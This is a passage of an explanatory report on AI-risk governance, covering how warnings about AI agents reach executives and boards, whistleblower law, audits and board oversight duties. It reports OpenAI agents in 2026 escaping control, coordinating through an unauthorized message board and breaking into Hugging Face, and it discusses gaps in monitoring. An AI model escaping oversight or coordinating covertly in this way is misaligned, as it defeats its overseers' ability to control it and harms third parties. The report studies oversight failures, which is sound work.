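The procedure has weaknesses. It applies most strongly to severe alerts, so its effect depends heavily on who decides which alerts are severe. A hacking test will produce many alerts that look alarming but turn out to be routine, and staff facing a release date will be tempted to dismiss the next one as another false alarm. In August, OpenAI was still developing the triggers, and it described the decision rights as something the procedure would include. It was also working on tools to shut tests down automatically if nobody answered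 a page, which would at least prevent a test from continuing because everyone was asleep when the warning arrived.

The rules also do not help where no monitor is running. In October 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in July had gaps in coverage. To prevent such gaps, OpenAI requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools.

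The published plan also does little about the problem raised by the two employees who sent the emails. It covers misbehavior that a monitor or an employee has detected, but the two employees were warning that nobody could detect it. The plan would be more useful if it required executives who turn down requests for more monitoring to record their reasons, and someone not working to the release schedule to review them.

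### California's lawsuit and the missing records

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state wants the court to order changes, return money that people lost and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. The attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has been open about what happened.

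*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. But different people at OpenAI knew different things. The state's claim that OpenAI had obvious signs in June and OpenAI's claim that the leaders of its July response didn't know about the message board could both be true. The emails are more damaging than the alert on the question of what OpenAI knew, because they raised the lack of monitoring directly with top executives.

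If the figure of 80 incidents is accurate, staff who had seen dozens of agents escape might well have thought that one more wasn't worth reporting. That many incidents would also make it harder to believe that leaders had no reason to ask about the latest one.

OpenAI has not publicly identified the internal team that saw the message board in May, or explained why the leaders of the July response didn't hear about it. It also hasn't said who approved the restart on 7 July, or whether the board committee that oversees safety had heard of any of this before 20 July. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the incident for OpenAI, but their task was to assess how the models behaved, not what employees told each other. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing its own response. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that two people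 who worked on the investigation were among the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October.

The lawsuit may make some of the records public. The most useful would be whatever the responders wrote down on 27 June. If they mentioned the message board, and the leaders of the July response could have looked up that record, the leaders did not know a fact that was already in their own department's files. If the responders wrote only that a hacking test had set off an alert, the most important detail was missing from the warning before anyone could pass it on.

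## Which reporting lines carry technical findings to the top?

OpenAI's responders had identified the agents' message board by 27 June, yet the leaders of its July response didn't know about it. Most large organizations have formal routes for risk information so that a warning doesn't depend on someone thinking to mention it. Many use the three-lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line runs an activity and manages its risks day to day. In the second line, specialists in risk, security and compliance advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

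At the appliance seller, the first line consists of the engineer, the product manager and the customer service staff who work with the refund agent. The security head is in the second line. The first line knew that nothing enforced the $200 limit, but the second line relied on a form that omitted this, much as NASA's reviewers relied on the booster engineers' analysis.

An internal auditor could have found the missing limit by using the agent's credentials to request a $500 refund in a test copy of the payment system. But auditors examine only a sample of a company's activities, and their audits are often a year or more apart, so they might not have reached this agent until it had lost money. Many companies with 800 employees have no internal auditors.

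### Which executive should be responsible for AI risk?

Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue between December 2025 and February 2026. Only 49% of the organizations had a chief information security officer (CISO), and just 11% of the leaders considered legal, compliance and risk staff critical to their objectives. Deloitte, which sells advice on these matters, recommends that every significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and a risk owner, with one person accountable for the outcome. Companies that follow this recommendation must still decide which executive the risk owner reports to.

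| Executive in charge of AI risk | What they are well placed to hear | What they may miss or play down |
|---|---|---|
| Chief information officer | Technical faults, because the engineers often work for them | Problems with projects that their own department promised to deliver |
| Security head | Intrusions, leaked data and excessive permissions | Harm without an intruder, such as an improper refund |
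| Chief risk officer | How an agent's risks compare with the company's other risks | Technical details that staff drop when they turn a finding into a rating |
| Chief AI officer | Failures that recur across departments | Reasons to slow down, if the company judges them by how widely it uses AI |

These tendencies are inferred from what each executive controls and what the company rewards, not from measurements. They suggest that the person who can stop an agent shouldn't also get credit for launching it. A company without a risk officer could give its finance chief the power to stop agents.

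Most security heads work for the technology executives whose projects they review. CSO Online's *It’s time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026) reports that 64% report into IT, 11% to the chief executive and 5% to a chief risk officer. Splunk's *The path to digital resilience starts with your board* (2025) reports that 82% interact directly with the chief executive. But a security head who thinks the chief information officer's agent is unsafe would have to criticize their own boss to the chief executive.

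Most security heads also speak to the board, though briefly. IT Brew's *CISOs are meeting with board leaders but are they being heard* (2026) reports on a survey of 653 security heads, 95% of whom gave the board regular updates. Of those who met the board quarterly, about three in four had 30 minutes or less, which is at most two hours a year for all of the company's security matters. The article also reports that 53% of board respondents wanted better reporting on evolving threats. That is probably nine people, because the research included only 17 directors, according to SecurityBrief US's *CISOs brief boards often but lack strategic influence* (2026).

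### Does the reporting line change the report?

None of those figures compare security heads who report to different executives. Varghese and Bui (2026) write in *From Oversight to Resilience* that there is limited evidence on how a security head's position affects incident response, and they are now studying the question using companies' annual reports. Better evidence comes from banks and internal auditors.

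*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared banks during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better stock returns and return on equity than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or elsewhere. This fits the idea that a direct line helps warnings reach the board, but banks with such a line may also be more cautious in other ways.

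An experiment on auditors points in the opposite direction. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010), 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud. They gave lower assessments when they reported to the board's audit committee than when they reported to management, because they felt more personally threatened by reporting a high risk to the committee. One plausible reason for this is that auditors who alarm the board embarrass managers they still have to work with.

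A later experiment suggests that career prospects matter too. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground* (2018), 79 internal auditors assessed an investment on which management and the audit committee disagreed. When the company used internal audit as a training ground for future managers, auditors who reported to management gave risk assessments closer to what management wanted. The reporting line made no significant difference when the company did not use internal audit this way.

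A direct line to the board therefore seems to help only if the people who use it don't depend on the managers they criticize. The same may be true of technology staff. Okoone's *Enterprise IT’s retreat from skepticism is fueling AI hype* argues that IT leaders soften risk assessments once a chief executive has publicly backed an AI project. The article is a vendor's opinion without data, but the auditors' behavior makes the claim believable.

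### What AI laboratories promise to report

AI laboratories publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two of the criteria are whether the company has an established system for collecting risk data and reporting it to senior management and the board, and whether it has defined escalation procedures for incidents.

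| Company | Reporting risk to senior management and the board | Escalation procedures for incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 25% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% |
| Amazon | 50% | 25% |
| Meta | 25% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 75% |
| Magic | 10% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% |

Companies that promise the best routine reports often promise little about emergencies, and vice versa. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, commits to sending its executives detailed test results at least every six months. NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills but has almost no formal reporting to leaders. A company's overall score is a poor guide to either, because reporting to leaders makes up less than 1% of it.

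The scores measure what companies have published, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Still, OpenAI's two scores match what went wrong in 2026. Its stronger score was for the report that staff compile before a release, but the warnings about the message board arose during testing. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes a plan for judging how severe a safety incident is and notifying the right teams. Around the end of that month, an internal team saw agents using the message board, and the leaders responsible for incidents apparently didn't hear about it. The framework mainly covers released models, so staff may not have thought that the plan applied to a test.

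### Can a safety advisory group go past the chief executive?

Some laboratories have an internal panel that reviews test results and advises on releases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 gives this role to the company's Safety Advisory Group. Before a release, staff compile the model's test results in a Capabilities Report. If the model could help cause severe harm, they also write a Safeguards Report on its protections and the remaining risk. The group reviews the reports and can recommend the release, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards.

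The group can't block a release. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms, makes every final decision and can do so without consulting the group. The framework doesn't give the group an explicit right to take a disagreement to the board.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse a decision, and Altman no longer sits on it, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. But under the framework, the committee requests information from the chief executive or a designate. If that person had overruled the advisory group, the committee might have to learn it from them. OpenAI promises to document the group's recommendations and reasoning, so the committee could find out by asking for that record. OpenAI could make a simple improvement by sending the committee every recommendation that management rejects, without being asked.

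Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic's board had less need to ask for technical findings because it received the capability and safeguards reports themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, received them too, although the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decisions. Anthropic has since revised that policy.

An advisory group also depends on the staff who write its reports. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). It matters whether the teams that now do this work also have a release date to meet, even if they run as many tests as before.

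### What could internal auditors add?

Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI, scored zero for involving internal audit in AI governance. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose a chief audit executive who would report to the board, work separately from the product and safety teams, and submit an audit plan for the board's approval. This would also help companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI meet its requirements to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

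Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them or how the company makes decisions. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists, can delay releases and go out of date quickly. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay valid for longer, but can miss technical failures. For example, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

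To learn whether warnings reach leaders, auditors need incident records and interviews with staff, because organization charts and policies show only how a company intends to work. At OpenAI, for example, they could trace who read the alert of 27 June, what each person understood and where it stopped. Access to the models is riskier, because a leak could let criminals misuse them. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms and time-limited access, and favor a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists.

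Audits can also be too slow. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite a figure from the research group Epoch AI that a major new AI model comes out about every 110 days. An annual audit could therefore miss three releases. A quick review takes six to eight weeks, but frequent reviews take engineers and safety staff away from their work.

The experiments on auditors also raise doubts about the auditors' independence. A laboratory would probably recruit many of its AI auditors from its own technical teams. Gomez and colleagues recommend a waiting period before such people audit controls they helped design. A waiting period doesn't help with auditors who hope to return to a research team and don't want to offend its managers. The board could reduce that pressure by setting the auditors' pay and promotion itself and barring them from moving straight to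 a team they have audited.

### Should rules or judgment decide what goes up?

Audits mostly reveal afterwards whether warnings reached decision-makers. To help warnings reach them, a company can require staff to report certain events or let staff decide what to report. Under Amazon's framework, if a model exceeds a set threshold for a dangerous ability, the testers must tell the head of the model's development team, the chief security officer and a company lawyer. The testers therefore don't have to decide whether to report an embarrassing result. But the rule doesn't cover a model just below the threshold, or a danger that no one thought to test for.

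Broad rules can also send leaders too many reports. If 100 of the appliance seller's customers push hard each month, the agent's tested failure rates imply about 63 breaches of company policy, but only about five refunds above $200. A chief executive might read five reports a month but would soon ignore 63. A rule based on possible damage is therefore more useful than one that covers every departure from policy.

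People still need to use judgment when no rule covers an event. Before May 2026, few companies would have thought to write a rule about agents leaving notes for each other on a software server. OpenAI's new escalation triggers cover unauthorized coordination, but the next surprise will probably be something they don't cover. Staff need an easy way to report things that merely seem odd, and someone other than the chief executive needs to read those reports.

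In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same terrain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Since 1976, American aviation staff have been able to report such near misses confidentially to NASA, which can't punish them. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

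In 2001, Denmark passed a law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents, kept the reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment if they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Most of these incidents had presumably been happening before the law too, so controllers had seen far more than they passed on. Because the law introduced the duty and the protection together, the figures can't show how much each contributed. They also measure reports rather than safety, and a similar increase could overwhelm an organization without enough people to read the reports.

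The comparison with AI agents fails in several respects. Controllers have a precise definition of when two aircraft are too close, while engineers often disagree about whether an agent's behavior is serious. A lesson about a mountain stays true for decades, but one about an agent may not hold for the next model. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to report hazards, because those hazards endanger their own lives. The Danish figures are therefore good evidence that people report more when they have a duty to report and don't fear punishment, but weak evidence that executives would act on what they heard.

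### A one-page report on an agent

Executives need a short summary that keeps the facts most likely to change their decision. OpenAI requires its Safeguards Reports to cover how harm could occur, how well the safeguards work, what risk remains and any limitations of the information. It also commits to recording why it accepts a risk and what could make that reasoning fail. Okoone adds the question of whether technology enforces an agent's limits or they depend on the model following its instructions. That question would have exposed the appliance seller's problem. Before launch, a page on the refund agent could read as follows.

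| Heading | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| What it can do | Pay refunds of any size without approval |
| What enforces its limits | Only its instructions; the payment system doesn't enforce the $200 limit |
| Worst test results | Broke policy in 9 of 40 conversations with pushy customers, and paid more than $200 in two |
| What nobody has tested | Customers who copy wording that worked for someone else |
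| Behavior since the last report | Not yet in use; later reports list complaints, reversals and refunds above $200 |
| How to stop it | No separate switch; stopping it also stops delivery tracking and doesn't recover money already paid |
| Possible loss | About $4,500 a month if pushy customers stay rare; no fixed limit if successful wording spreads |
| Decision needed | Launch now, launch with a supervisor approving every refund, or wait for credentials with a $200 limit |
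| Who accepts the risk, and until when | A named executive, until a set date, any refund above $200, or any change of model, tools or permissions |
| Engineer's recommendation | Wait for the new credentials |

The page leaves out the 97% success rate because that figure wouldn't change the decision. The engineer should write the test results and the recommendation, and managers should be able to comment on both but not edit either. Everyone from the product manager to the chief executive should receive the same page, so that no one has to rely on another person's summary.

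The board needs summary figures instead of a page for every agent. Deloitte suggests measures such as the share of agents with a named owner and the time it takes to revoke an agent's access. The appliance seller's directors would learn more from the number of agents that can move money without an enforced limit and the name of whoever accepted that risk.

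## What can staff do when a warning stops at their manager?

A one-page report on an agent helps only if the manager who receives it passes it on. Suppose the appliance seller's engineer sends the page to the product manager, who has already promised a launch date and does nothing with it. The engineer could still go to the manager's boss, a hotline, a director, a regulator or a journalist. Going further from the team makes it harder for one manager to block the warning, but it usually also puts the engineer's job at greater risk.

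In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (reprinted in full in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*). All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The signers wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. They said whistleblower laws didn't help much, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks weren't yet regulated. They wanted companies to allow criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked companies not to punish staff who publish confidential information after other processes have failed.

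One of the others, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the company responded to the letter by mentioning that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that the signers made few specific allegations, though the agreements they complained about may have kept them from making more.

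### What California's law changed

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has met part of the signers' request. Its whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained an AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations or have started to. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. As of late January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list has probably grown since.

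The law's strongest protection is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them. They are protected even if they are wrong, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. They may report to a manager or to another covered employee with authority to investigate, but they may also go to the state attorney general or a federal authority without trying the company first.

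A risk counts as catastrophic only if a model will foreseeably contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model evading the control of its developer or user, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. LawAI notes that New York's law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

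Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Each month, the company must tell the person who made a report what it is doing about the matter. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

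This rule is a direct remedy for warnings that are *not escalated*, since no manager can decide to keep them from the board. But it covers only what employees submit through the channel. If an engineer warns a manager and the manager ignores it, the warning doesn't reach the directors unless the engineer submits it again through the channel.

A quarter can also be too long to wait. At OpenAI, about 46 days passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board and the break-in at Hugging Face. If someone had used the channel at once and the directors received reports every 91 days, the report would have had about an even chance of reaching them before the break-in. The law sets only a minimum, so a company could send urgent reports the same day. Nothing in this section requires directors to act on a report.

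The channel may also fail to keep employees anonymous. If only four people know about a weakness, a report about it has only four possible sources. LawAI points out that the law doesn't explicitly bar companies from trying to identify the person who reported. The law also lets employees use the channel in good faith, but protects them from punishment only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. Someone with an honest hunch could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this section.

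### Would the engineer be protected?

An engineer who maintains software servers at a large AI laboratory in California might notice that agents have reached the internet against the rules. The first question is whether this engineer is a covered employee. Read broadly, the term includes most people who work on security, because unauthorized access to a model can count as a critical safety incident if it causes harm. It could also be read narrowly to include only the safety team, and no court is known to have decided the question.

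The engineer must then connect the internet access to harm as large as the law requires. Agents that get around a network restriction are arguably evading their developer's control, which is on the list. But the engineer would also need a reason to think that this could contribute to a disaster, and notes asking for a missing file would hardly be enough. Evidence that the agents were breaking into other systems would be much stronger. The engineer therefore has the least protection early on, when a warning would be most useful.

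A report that the company has broken the law is easier to protect. Any employee in California can make one, including a report that a developer has violated SB 53's rules on safety frameworks and incidents.

| Who reports, and what | Likely position in California |
|---|---|
| A laboratory's safety tester, who reasonably believes that an agent evading its controls could cause a billion-dollar cyberattack | Protected |
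| A server engineer at the same laboratory, with the same belief | Depends on whether a court counts the engineer as covered |
| Any employee of the laboratory who reasonably believes it hid an incident it had to report | Protected, because hiding it would be illegal |
| A contractor who tests the laboratory's models | Probably not protected |
| An engineer at the appliance seller, who reports that nothing enforces the refund limit | Not protected unless the problem breaks a law |

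SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, which is a large gap because laboratories often hire them to attack and evaluate models. Early drafts of the bill covered them, along with board members and corporate officers, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An analysis for the California Assembly lists their removal among the late changes to the bill.

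The appliance seller's engineer is in the last row because the company has never trained a frontier model, so SB 53's whistleblower section doesn't apply to it. California's general law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation, but the missing limit alone is only a business risk, because a company can legally run an agent that can overpay its own customers. The engineer might well be protected if the same agent exposed customers' personal data. Most companies that use agents don't build frontier models, so most engineers who see such a problem have only their employer's policies to rely on.

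Even protected employees may find it hard to get redress. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee even without the report. This burden of proof favors the employee, who can also recover legal fees and ask a court for a temporary order. The court must consider whether the punishment would discourage colleagues from reporting. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

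### Federal proposals and European law

The United States has no general whistleblower law that covers private employees who warn of a danger that isn't illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe before someone may speak up.

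In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill with nearly the same protections, extended to contractors. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act has its own version. Congress had not enacted any of these by August 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three further bills that would give a new federal regulator power to block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its protections.

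European law covers more people and more employers than SB 53. A 2019 European Union directive requires most employers with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It protects employees, contractors and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It also protects people who go public if earlier reports led to no proper action, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure.

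Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has applied the directive to reports of violations of the Act. A report must still concern a breach of law. If the appliance seller were in Germany, its 800 employees would have a reporting channel, but the refund limit probably wouldn't qualify as a breach there either. A laboratory's staff would be better placed, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk could be illegal.

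### Do employees use hotlines?

Employees do use hotlines, but rarely for this sort of problem. NAVEX, a large supplier of corporate hotlines, has in recent years found a median of about 1.5 reports a year for every 100 employees. At that rate the appliance seller would receive 12 a year, many of them about pay, colleagues or managers. A warning about an agent might arrive once in several years, and the person who opened it would probably work in human resources and not know what credentials without a spending limit are. A hotline for technical warnings needs a technical reader who doesn't work for the team the warning is about.

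More hotline reports seem to be a good sign, so a board may be wrong to take pride in a silent hotline. In 2020 the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch published a study of more than a million reports to NAVEX hotlines at public American companies. Compared with similar companies, those with one standard deviation more reports had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over the next three years.

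The study can't show that the reports caused the improvement. Companies whose managers listen may both receive more reports and get into less trouble, and starting a hotline won't make a bad manager good. The reports also covered ordinary misconduct, where a reader can usually tell whether something is wrong. Still, as with the Danish air traffic controllers, a low number of reports may reflect how willing people are to report more than how many problems there are.

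Employees have reason to be careful about taking a warning past their manager. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases where a named employee revealed the fraud, that person said they were fired, quit under duress or were given significantly different duties. These were public scandals, so the figure probably overstates the danger of a quiet internal report. But employees hear about the scandals rather than the quiet reports that went well.

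### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI told CBS News that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on. A week later, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has described a pattern of misconduct with several violations but hasn't published the details. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal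 phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Each gives a different account of the reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports.
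- Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she says she had asked the IT department to remove it. In the joint letter, Korbak and colleagues add that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. The letter describes this work as coordinated with board members and top executives, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

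They addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak, and that nobody could tell what was allowed if normal conduct in September could end a career in October. They asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations. Later that month, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the company what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal.

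The published evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish personnel records or the information it says the researchers mishandled, but without those records, outsiders can't compare what the three did with the written rules or with what OpenAI tolerated from others. SB 53 may not settle it either, because METR and Redwood Research aren't among the recipients it lists, and Korbak describes his contact with METR as ordinary work, not whistleblowing.

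No one has published data on whether OpenAI's staff now speak up less. The researchers' fear is plausible even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because people who don't know exactly which rule a colleague broke tend to avoid anything similar. Clear rules would help whether or not the account is accurate.

### Can staff disclose risks without giving away secrets?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the Right to Warn letter soon after it appeared. He wrote that disclosing confidential information from AI laboratories "can be outright dangerous", and that the letter would let safety staff decide for themselves what to reveal. Criminals could use a description of how an agent escaped to repeat the escape, and a leaked training method could help a less careful rival. An employee who sees one part of a project may also misjudge the danger, and can't take back a secret once it is published.

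Achiam also argued that laboratories let staff talk openly about AI risk because they trust staff to keep company secrets. If they lost that trust, managers might share technical details with fewer people, which would make the next problem more likely to go unnoticed.

These arguments are good ones against a general right to publish, but much weaker against a right to tell a regulator or the board. The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it first. SB 53 is narrower still and protects reports only to certain people inside the company and to public authorities. A useful warning also rarely needs the most dangerous details. An OpenAI engineer could have told a director in June that agents were communicating without permission and that the test was still running, without describing the weakness the agents had exploited.

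However, regulators can leak too. LawAI notes that California doesn't require its attorney general to keep these reports anonymous or confidential, and that the state needs more experts who can judge them. A secure system for receiving reports would answer part of Achiam's objection and make employees more willing to submit them.

Staff who find no safe way to pass on a warning can still resign publicly without revealing any secrets. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites people who said that an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely motivated a bipartisan AI safety bill that senators were working on in September 2026. But someone who resigns can no longer read the logs, and the company loses a person who was willing to raise the alarm.

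## What must a board know, and what follows if it does not ask?

SB 53 requires large AI laboratories to pass staff warnings to their directors, but its whistleblower section doesn't specify what the directors must do with them. For most large American companies, those duties come from Delaware corporate law, since about two thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in the state.

A board hires and supervises the chief executive and decides how much risk the company may take. Its members usually have other jobs and meet perhaps six to ten times a year, and most of what they read comes from the managers they supervise. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on reports from officers and carefully chosen experts. But under their duty of oversight, directors must also try in good faith to maintain a reporting system and respond to warnings.

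### The two failures in *Caremark*

Directors' duty to supervise a company dates from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals. Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's main corporate court, described how directors could be liable for failing in this duty. In 2006 the state's Supreme Court confirmed that directors can be liable if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Without a reporting system, a fact may be *not observed* or *not escalated*. Failure to monitor includes cases where warnings are *not acted on*.

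Both require bad faith, which means the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Even gross negligence isn't enough, because most large companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for it.

Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, and any money goes to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues. Shareholders can bypass the board only if at least half of the directors couldn't judge the matter impartially, usually because they would probably be liable themselves. Judges therefore dismiss most of these cases before hearing any evidence.

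### Ice cream and airliners

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, the complaint alleged that the board had no committee monitoring food safety and set aside no regular time to discuss it, and that nobody required management to send the directors safety reports. Managers reported to the board on operations and chose whether to mention food safety. According to JD Supra, the court held that directors' duty of oversight "would be a chimera" if discretionary reporting were enough for something "essential and mission critical".

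The decision only let the case go ahead. The trial ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) considered a win for the directors highly probable, although the court had appeared surprised by their testimony about the company's reporting system. An $8 billion oversight claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, but the parties settled on the second day.

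Boeing's shareholders sued after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Quimbee's summary, *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, they alleged that no committee was directly responsible for airplane safety and that no regular process required management to tell the board about safety concerns. Employees' complaints could therefore stop with managers. The shareholders also alleged that the directors had ignored the warning from the first crash. In 2021 the court allowed both claims to proceed, and Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million and a long list of reforms.

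In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and shareholders sued again. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), written by Morgan Zurn, the judge who had decided the first case, describes a board that had changed a great deal. It discussed safety at every meeting. Its new safety committee, whose members had relevant expertise, met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and reports on serious incidents were supposed to reach directors within 24 hours where practicable. The shareholders filled 95 pages with reports the board had received and called nearly all of them red flags. Zurn agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is" and dismissed the case.

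The reforms protected the directors in court, but the information they received was still too general to reveal the problem. Workers had removed four bolts from the door plug to make a repair, hadn't put them back and hadn't recorded the removal. In 2022 and 2023 the directors read that the aviation regulator had taken formal compliance actions against Boeing, but the shareholders couldn't show that the directors knew what those actions were about. The directors also read that workers were still wrongly certifying steps as complete, and that efforts to stop this had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Management had a plan for that problem, so Zurn counted it as a yellow flag.

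### SolarWinds and business risk

Courts give directors wide discretion over which lawful business risks to take, but no discretion to let the company break the law.

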